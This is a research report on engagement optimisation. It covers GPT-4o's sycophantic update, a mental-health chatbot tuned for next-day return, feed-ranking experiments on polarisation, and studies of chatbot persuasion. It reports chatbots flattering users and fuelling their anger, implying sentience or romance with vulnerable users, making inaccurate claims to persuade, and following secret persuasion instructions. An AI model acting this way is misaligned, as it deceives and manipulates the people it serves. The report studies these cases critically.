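OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

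OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and the weight of each affects the result. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' ratings, along with changes to memory and to how recent the model's information was. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the ratings had probably increased it because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

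The tests before release mostly looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release, thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It chose to trust the test results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

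The A/B test and the new reward both relied on how users reacted, so people who enjoyed being agreed with would raise the scores on both. The testers used a different standard. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before a release, and that it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good. Its account is candid about the decision but omits the weights of the reward signals and the results of the A/B tests, so outsiders can't check how much the ratings contributed.

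### A mental health chatbot tuned for next-day return

Slingshot AI optimises its mental health chatbot, Ash, for the share of users who return the next day. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which leaves the language model unchanged and rewrites its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation.

Each cycle starts with conversations from real users. AI agents search them for patterns that go with better or worse results, check how common the patterns are and write new versions of the prompt. Clinical experts review the new versions, and one to three of them go into an A/B test against the current prompt for about 48 hours. The version with the largest gain in next-day return replaces the current prompt, unless it increases safety violations or sycophancy.

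The measured gains over eight cycles multiply to 29.4 per cent, but Zhu and colleagues explain why that is too high. When a team picks the best of several noisy results, the winner has probably been lucky, so its measured gain overstates the true one. The researchers therefore moved each winner's result towards the average of all 19 candidates, about 1 per cent, moving the noisiest results furthest. This cut the last cycle's gain from 6.5 to 2.5 per cent and the total to 13.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of 4.4 to 22.7. If 30 out of every 100 users had come back before, about 34 would afterwards. Only two of the eight cycles gave a convincing result on their own.

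Next-day return is an odd target for a mental health service, since someone who feels better may have less reason to come back. Zhu and colleagues defend it by pointing out that the app records returns automatically, whereas symptom questionnaires burden users, and many people stop filling them in. They also cite research on Ash in which people who used it more improved more on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. They argue that Ash's main problem now is getting people to use it, and that enough users must return before anyone can measure longer-term benefits.

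The practical argument is about how easy return is to measure, and Zhu and colleagues call it a "convenient proxy" when they discuss the study's limitations. The link with the PHQ-9 is more relevant, but it could also arise because people who are getting better find it easier to keep using an app, and because those it doesn't help leave. Even if using Ash helps people, the extra visits gained by optimising for return may not help as much as the visits people were already making.

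The winning prompts are fairly reassuring. One of the two convincing gains came from a change labelled "Honest over agreeable". The final prompt tells the chatbot to let users decide how deep a conversation goes, give practical help when they ask for it and drop a subject when they want to. Optimising for users' return doesn't always favour flattery, at least when other checks are in place.

Those checks were needed in the fourth cycle, when a candidate prompt called "Conversational brevity" had an acceptable effect on return, but 13.8 per cent of its evaluated messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7 per cent under the current prompt. The company rejected it. Clinicians had already approved the prompt for testing, and its sycophancy showed up only in conversations with users. The reviewers could not foresee from the text how the model would behave, even though a system prompt is much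 easier to review than a model's parameters, because it is written in plain language and a reviewer can see what has changed.

Zhu and colleagues didn't keep a holdout group on the original prompt, because company policy forbids leaving users on a version it firmly believes is worse. The policy is understandable in a mental health service, but the evidence that a version was worse came largely from next-day return. A holdout group with regular PHQ-9 questionnaires could have shown whether eight rounds of optimisation improved users' health as well as their return rate.

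### Which messages go with longer conversations

If developers reward a chatbot for keeping people talking, it matters which kinds of message do so. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm from using chatbots. All of them showed signs of delusional thinking, such as believing they had discovered faster-than-light travel. The logs contain 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so the researchers used a language model to label the messages using 28 codes. On a sample of 560, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78 per cent of the time.

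For each code, the researchers estimated how much longer a conversation went on after a message with that code than after one without it, accounting for how far the conversation had already progressed. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot implied that it was sentient or attributed grand significance to the user's ideas.

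These are correlations, and Moore and colleagues allow for two explanations. Romantic messages may keep people talking, but people who are already attached to a chatbot may also talk for longer and draw more such messages from it. The participants are far from typical, since they came forward because of harm, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. The study can't show how common such conversations are, or that any company trained its chatbot to produce these messages.

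It does suggest that, before using conversation length as a reward, a developer should check whether romantic messages or claims of sentience actually prolong conversations. If they do, training on length would make them more frequent, even if nobody at the company wanted that. The developer could find out by randomly assigning users to versions of a chatbot with and without such messages, and measuring both conversation length and users' wellbeing.

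## Measuring what feeds do to people

Researchers have run randomised comparisons of this kind on social media feeds for several years. They usually compare an algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Some studies compare the posts in the two feeds. Others keep people on one feed or the other for weeks and then ask about their opinions. A feed can be full of angry posts without making its readers angrier in the long run, so an overseer needs both kinds of evidence.

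### What engagement ranking selects

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw these tweets in random order and reported, for each one, which emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

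Tweets from the ranked feed expressed more anger than those from the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD) overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 SD each. People felt worse about the other side after reading political tweets from the ranked feed than after reading those from the chronological feed, by 0.17 SD.

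Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall (0.06 SD), but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (0.18 SD). Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so the feed that kept people on Twitter longer was not the one whose political tweets they said they preferred.

Milli and colleagues also ranked the tweets collected for each person by that person's stated preferences and kept the top ten. This hypothetical feed contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's, mostly because it dropped tweets from political opponents. Tweets attacking the other side stayed about as common. An overseer who wants a platform to rank by survey answers should therefore check whether people see fewer opposing views as a result. The test had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half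 of them picked by engagement ranking, so a platform with a larger supply might find civil posts from opponents that people would welcome.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They gave their reactions right after reading each tweet, so the study can't show whether those reactions lasted.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked whether X's feed ranking favours what people care about more generally (*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*). In September and October 2024 they surveyed 715 American X users about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts these people followed, and the researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed.

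They then compared two orderings of the values for each person, one by personal importance and one by how much the ranking favoured them. A correlation of 1 means that the orders match, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that one reverses the other. People had chosen to follow accounts that broadly shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. For X's selection from those accounts' posts, the correlation was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A replication found −0.20 and 0.04, so the mismatch looks reliable for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans.

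Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched people's values, in both parties. Replies showed almost no such relationship, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. X's formula gives a predicted reply far more weight than a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats argue with posts they dislike, and that the system then shows them more such posts. They haven't tested this causally, and their data on individual behaviour are thin. They had 961 labelled likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only 6.8 per cent of engagement was replies, which suggests about 65 replies in total.

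Stanford HAI's news article about the research, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts in the study show the opposite pattern.

Engagement ranking can also favour extreme content when people with extreme views engage more than others. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small news site on which a click raised an article's popularity by 1, and a click followed by a highlight raised it by 1 + η in total. With η set to 100, one reader who clicked and highlighted counted as much as 101 readers who only clicked. People with extreme views highlighted more often, so the articles they preferred moved up the list, and less extreme readers then clicked on what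 they found near the top.

In an experiment, the researchers compared a neutral list with one that strongly rewarded highlighting and used separate rankings for left, centre and right. The second led to more extreme and more polarised reading. The experiment measured clicks, not opinions, and it changed both features together, so estimates of their separate effects come only from simulations.

Low-quality news has a similar advantage. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) analysed more than 10 million posts on seven platforms and found that a user's posts linking to lower-quality news sites drew more engagement than the same user's posts linking to better ones. Comparing posts by the same person rules out the explanation that people who share poor sources have more engaged followers.

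### Switching the ranking off and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed in place of the ranked one. According to Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, those users engaged less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the academics detected no change in their political attitudes or in affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Related experiments that reduced reshared posts, posts from like-minded sources or political advertisements also left attitudes unchanged.

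The chronological-feed experiment measured what happens when people who are used to a ranked feed lose it. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of both losing and gaining a ranked feed on X. X let users choose between a chronological and a ranked feed, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about three-quarters had used the ranked feed before the experiment and the rest had used the chronological one.

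Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 SD. The switch also moved an index of opinions on policy and current news 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, with a 95 per cent range of 0.04 to 0.21. A shift of 0.12 SD would take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. On one question in the index, 25 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Affective polarisation and party identification didn't change.

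Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. If it had fully reversed the effect of switching the ranking on, the index would have moved about 0.12 SD in a liberal direction. Instead, the estimate was 0.02 SD in a conservative direction, and its p-value implies a range from roughly 0.03 SD liberal to 0.06 SD conservative. That range rules out a full reversal, so the results for switching on and switching off differ in more than statistical significance.

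Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. X's ranking showed users more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, whose share fell from 27 to 11 per cent. It boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. People who had used the ranked feed for years had presumably followed such accounts already, and they kept following them when the researchers removed the ranking.

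This explanation also fits experiments in which people stopped using a platform and so no longer saw posts from the accounts they followed. In 2018, leaving Facebook reduced polarisation. In 2020, it seemed to reduce support for Trump, although that result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

The experiment had no group that switched the ranking on and later off again, which would have been the most direct test. Instead, Gauthier and colleagues compared people who had chosen different feeds before the experiment. The two groups differed somewhat in age and education. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but people who seek out a chronological feed may also react differently to a ranked one for reasons no survey recorded. The evidence on followed accounts comes only from the 2,387 participants who shared their account names, 556 of whom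 had started on the chronological feed. For most participants, the only evidence that they stayed on the assigned feed is their own report.

The change in opinion seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

### Changing which posts rank highly

Other researchers have kept the ranked feed but changed its order. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts on X that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. Moving these posts up increased affective polarisation, and moving them down reduced it. After ten days the effect was about 2.1 degrees on a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Milli and colleagues note that moving the hostile posts down didn't reduce how much people liked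 and shared.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended this method to Facebook, Reddit and X and to a much longer period, from September 2024 to February 2025. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might benefit society, chose three entries and added two of their own. Their browser extension intercepted each feed before it appeared and sent it to a server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. The control group's feeds also went to the server but came back unchanged after the same half-second delay, so that participants could not guess their group from the loading speed.

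| Algorithm | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of either party |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats |
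| Add News | Inserted news on topics matched to the user, from 95 credible sources of varied politics |

The index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, averaged over the five algorithms and 9,386 participants. That would move a person in the middle of the scale by about one percentile. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the change equals about two and a half years of growth.

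The result is statistically significant only at the 5 per cent level, and the team tested ten main outcomes, so chance could explain it more easily than the p-value suggests. All five algorithms moved polarisation in the same direction, which supports the result, but they share a control group, so they aren't fully independent tests. Add News (0.044 SD) and the version that also moved toxic posts down (0.042 SD) each had a significant effect on its own. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

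Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by about 19 on X. The rise on X shows that a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform. But participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media (by 0.038 SD), mainly in the groups that received added news or posts challenging stereotypes. Both algorithms inserted posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow. A platform that measured only polarisation, or only time on X, would have missed this worsening of users' experience.

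Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the last survey. Dropout was similar across the groups, so the comparison between them is probably fair, but those who stayed may not resemble those who left. The extension also worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, partly because journalists and politicians would write posts to suit the new ranking. That is plausible, but people might also learn to imitate the tone the algorithm rewards without becoming any less hostile.

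### Why the results seem to disagree

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Affective polarisation | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | Ranking switched off | Up to three months | No effect detected | No effect on political attitudes; less engagement |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on | Seven weeks | No effect detected | Opinions 0.12 SD more conservative; more engagement |
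| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched off | Seven weeks | No effect detected | No significant change in opinions or engagement |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down | Ten days | 2.1 degrees lower | No fall in likes and shares |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | Six months | 1.5 degrees lower | Time down on Facebook and Reddit, up on X |

Some of the disagreement disappears when results for switching algorithmic ranking off are separated from results for switching it on. Meta's null result is consistent with the null result for switching X's ranking off, and neither contradicts the effect of switching X's ranking on.

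The two experiments' results for polarisation are also closer than they look. For people who switched the ranking on in the X experiment, the figures Gauthier and colleagues report imply a range of about −0.04 to 0.03 SD for a combined index of polarisation and partisanship. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found an effect of 0.027 SD, which would fit inside that range in either direction. The X experiment therefore rules out a large effect on polarisation but could easily have missed one that small.

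Switching to a chronological feed also changes many things at once. On X in 2023, it brought back news, removed some activist posts, and showed people posts with far fewer likes. Some of these changes may increase hostility between parties while others reduce it, leaving little overall effect. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position of hostile posts, which made any effect of those posts easier to detect.

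Opinions on current events probably change more easily than feelings about the parties, which many Americans have held for most of their lives. Timing also matters. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt straight after each tweet, when a reaction is strongest, whereas the Meta researchers waited between two weeks and three months.

Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 also had different owners, users and ranking systems. X has since replaced its ranking system, so readers cannot apply the 0.12 SD figure to its current feed.

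The experiments in all five rows of the table changed the feeds of a few thousand volunteers while everyone else on the platform carried on as before, so they can't measure how ranking affects what people post. If ranking has led politicians and journalists to write angrier posts, those posts appear in chronological feeds too, and comparing the two feeds won't reveal the effect.

### When an experiment changes the system

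A feed's ranking model keeps learning from its users during an experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a 2022 case in which this learning apparently reversed the effect the platform wanted. One of China's largest short-video apps, with more than 400 million daily users, asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For one week, the app gave these videos a small boost in the ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 per cent of users. The boost stopped for each person once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

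Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users who were eligible for the boost with 100,000 who were not. During the campaign, the eligible users spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app in those early hours and 2.18 per cent more time overall. Eight weeks later, their night-time use was still 3.6 per cent higher.

The researchers think the ranking model had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. Because it seldom showed them any, it had little data to correct the error. The campaign supplied that data, and the model then recommended more of what these people would watch. In the following weeks, their feeds contained a larger share of videos about games, anime and sport, which tend to interest the same people as celebrity videos do. Viewing time did not increase for live streams, which the feed's ranking doesn't control. That counts against the idea that the campaign had simply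 made people fonder of the app.

Luo and colleagues inferred this process from the app's records and couldn't inspect the model. The size of the effect also calls for some caution. Only 18 per cent of the eligible group saw a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The estimates imply that a single video of under thirty seconds nearly doubled night-time use among people who saw one because of the boost. The researchers describe the effects as unusually large for so small a change to the feed, and repeating the experiment on another platform would make them easier to believe.

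If they are right about the cause, ordinary A/B tests can mismeasure the effect of a change, because both groups usually share parts of one ranking model and what the model learns from one group can alter the feeds of the other. For example, if a change raises use by 10 per cent in the treated group and, through the shared model, by 3 per cent in the control group, the comparison will show a difference of only about 7 per cent. Luo and colleagues expect this leakage to have been small in their case, because only a tenth of users were eligible and each user's own history influences their feed most. Any leakage would make their estimates too low. It could be much larger in a test on half of all users.

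The effects can also carry over into the next experiment. If a new test starts the week after the campaign, some users' feeds will still be adjusting to the campaign. Randomly reassigning everyone spreads those users evenly between the new groups, which keeps the comparison fair, but the control group's "normal" feed is no longer the one people had before the campaign. If the platform keeps the old groups, it will mix the effects of the two changes.

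### What an overseer can ask for

To show that its ranking is harmless, a platform may cite a test in which users who went back to a chronological feed kept the same opinions. An overseer should ask what happened to people who were new to the ranking. That evidence is easiest to collect when a new system launches, by keeping a random group of users off it from the first day. Even the year-long holdouts that Moehring and colleagues recommend can mislead if they start late, because the users in them will already have followed accounts that the ranking showed them.

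Holdouts also need a list of outcomes fixed in advance, and the list should cover more than the one harm in the news. Anyone who had tested X in 2023 only for polarisation would have found no effect and missed the shift in policy opinions. A small average shift, such as 0.12 SD across all users, could also reflect a larger shift among some users and none among the rest. The overseer can ask for results by group if the samples are large enough.

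A right to switch off the ranking is still worth having, but using it may not undo the ranking's past effects. A platform could also show users which accounts they followed after a recommendation and let them unfollow them all in one step. It is unclear whether this would return opinions to where they started, but a platform could test it by offering the tool to a random half of the people who switch to a chronological feed.

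## Measuring how far generated messages and conversations persuade

Most experiments on persuasion by language models are much shorter than the feed experiments. A participant rates a statement, talks with a chatbot for about ten minutes and rates the statement again. A control group has no persuasive conversation.

Researchers have studied three kinds of outcome in this way. An attitude is how far someone agrees with a statement, often measured on a scale from 0 to 100. An intention is what someone says they will do, such as how they would vote if the election were today. An action is something they do, such as signing a petition or giving money away. A message could change attitudes without changing actions. For example, a charity could convince more people that child poverty matters without raising more money.

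### What moves attitudes

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments of this kind. Their three studies had 76,977 UK participants in total (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812) and used 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. In the average condition, a conversation moved attitudes by 9.4 points. Among people who initially disagreed, it moved them by 15.2 points.

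Some participants only read a 200-word message from the model. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points (41 per cent) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52 per cent) with GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the message alone had an effect of about 7 points, so a text that takes a minute to read was roughly two-thirds as persuasive as a nine-minute conversation.

To make the chatbots more persuasive, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model that predicted how far a reply would change the participant's attitude. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open-source models, but only 0.6 points to that of commercial models. The effect of one open-source model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching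 a much larger commercial model. Training a model to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect.

Changing the models' instructions worked about as well. Models told to fill the conversation with facts and evidence moved attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

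The models were less accurate when they used more facts. An automated checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate across all conditions. For the most persuasive version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent under the information instruction and 78 per cent under the others. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining all the most effective methods would move attitudes by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

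The information instruction doesn't help every model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), it made no difference on average and reduced GPT-4.1's effect on support for a policy from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Findings on training also differ between studies. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 people read texts on ten issues. Training on persuasive arguments raised a small model's effect by 0.30 SD, but further training to prefer the better of two arguments added no detectable gain. With about 167 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 0.2 SD.

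Chatbots now persuade people more than campaign advertisements do in these experiments. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) had found two versions of Anthropic's Claude about as persuasive as real advertisements. In the later benchmark, conversations with newer models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for an advertisement. The second comparison, on the minimum wage, is less reliable because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, and the researchers had to use an adjusted figure from the earlier experiments.

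### Attitudes and voting intentions in elections

In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for a candidate in three elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) summarises the main results. In an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 US election, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In 2025 experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points.

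Those are mostly changes in attitude. To measure voting intentions, the researchers surveyed people on how they would vote if the election were held that day. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, about one person in ten changed their answer in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes. Some would have changed their minds again before polling day or stayed at home.

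Waldron reports that the pro-Harris effect was roughly four times that of advertisements in earlier elections. Chen, Kalla and Le object to this kind of comparison because the advertisement figures come from different experiments with different participants. In their own immigration comparison, which avoids this problem, the chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive.

Facts mattered in these experiments too. A model became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from using them. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

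### AI against trained persuaders

A skilled person who can reply is a fairer comparison for AI than an advertisement, which can't. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. The participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, which were up to £1,000 for all but the random laypeople.

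| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in attitude (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Did best among 1,154 people in a four-round tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
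| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Another 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement could have been due to chance. The AI's lead over the debaters, measured within the same study each time, fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points.

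The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The researchers therefore tested a version limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95 per cent range of −1.7 to 1.6).

This is good evidence that volume explains the lead, although the restriction changed length and speed together, so it can't show which matters more. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. More claims may persuade because their effects add up, because one is more likely to suit the listener, or because they make a case look strong to someone who doesn't examine it.

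The rules of the contest probably put the human side at a disadvantage. Nobody could paste in text, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Campaign staff with a file of prepared answers would work faster than these debaters did.

### Signatures and donations

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people in the UK to sign one of eight real petitions. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and pressed the button. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

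The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most differed from those that produced the most signatures. The information instruction was among the best for changing attitudes but came last of eight strategies for signing, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies came first for signing, at 23.7 points. Attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

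Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on actions, but this result is uncertain. One experiment compared 15 versions and the other eight. With 15, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes a correlation hard to detect. The information instruction's poor performance is better evidence that ranking by attitude change can mislead someone who cares about actions.

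The contest with human experts also tested whether persuasion led people to act. Eighteen canvassers came from a UK firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children, the charity in Adena and Hager's Facebook campaign. They and an AI each tried to persuade participants to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p, compared with a neutral conversation. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

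The AI's lead of 14.7p has a 95 per cent range of 11.3p to 18.1p, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the donors were giving away a small sum they had just received, and the canvassers were communicating with strangers in text. The result doesn't establish how well the AI or the canvassers would do when asking for £10 a month.

### How long the effects last

Several teams contacted their participants again later.

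| Experiment | Outcome | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levers study (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Attitude | 1 month | 36 to 42 per cent |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | Attitude | 1 month | About a third |
| Immigration experiment of 2024 (Chen and colleagues) | Attitude | 5 weeks | 57 per cent |
| Contest with experts (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Attitude | 5 to 10 months | 14 per cent |
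| Donation experiment (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Action | About 4.5 months | None detected |

In the contest with experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the immigration experiment, the effect of a three-minute video of a teacher faded at the same rate as the chatbot's. AI persuasion therefore doesn't seem to wear off faster than human persuasion. The remaining effect also suggests that participants weren't just saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

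For the donation experiment, the last row of the table records a new decision about another £1. The conversation no longer made people more generous, but the charity kept the money from the first round. Similarly, a change in voting intention only has to last until polling day to affect the vote.

### Getting people to listen

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that persuasiveness is the "easy" part and getting someone's attention is the hard one. In the experiments, researchers paid for that attention. Participants in the donation study earned about £12 an hour and a typical conversation lasted ten minutes, so the researchers paid roughly £2 for a conversation in which the AI raised an extra 21p. Participants in these experiments also heard from only one persuader, with nobody arguing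 the other side as an opponent would in an election campaign. When both sides have good chatbots, much of their effect may cancel out.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report the best test of the attention problem in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject at the end.

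The open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, while eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved them by 0.034 SD, barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers treated a single question about a payment of $1,500 a month as an imaginary ballot. On that question, stated support shifted by 21 percentage points with the open conversation and 1 point with stealth persuasion.

The secret instructions rarely had a chance to work. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's version. Even then, four users in ten never saw one. The effect on a whole population is roughly the share of people reached multiplied by the effect on each of them:

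0.034 SD ≈ 0.51 × 0.07 SD

Here 0.51 is the extra share of users who met the assigned argument because of the instructions. Limited reach accounts for only half of the tenfold gap, since halving 0.36 would still leave 0.18. The rest comes from the smaller effect on those users, 0.07. The mentions were short, typically 54 words in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words on the subject in the open conversation. Many were also weeks old when users answered the final survey, whereas the other group answered straight after its conversation.

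Users whose chatbot had the secret instructions were slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it, by about 0.11 SD. A company could push harder, but it would probably lose more users. Velez and colleagues point out that they changed only the chatbot's instructions and kept them restrained, so a company that trained its model to persuade might have a larger effect.

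### The cost of a persuaded voter

Simon quotes an estimate by Chen and colleagues that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A 2025 version of the estimate, in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks*, gives the upper figure as $74. The calculation there shows how much the result depends on two assumptions.

The starting point is an effect of 5 percentage points about five weeks later, for advertisements and chatbots alike. Outside a survey, people pay less attention to advertisements, so the researchers assumed that an advertisement would keep 1 per cent of its effect, or 0.05 points. At $50 per thousand impressions, the sum is:

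($50 / 1,000) / 0.0005 = $100

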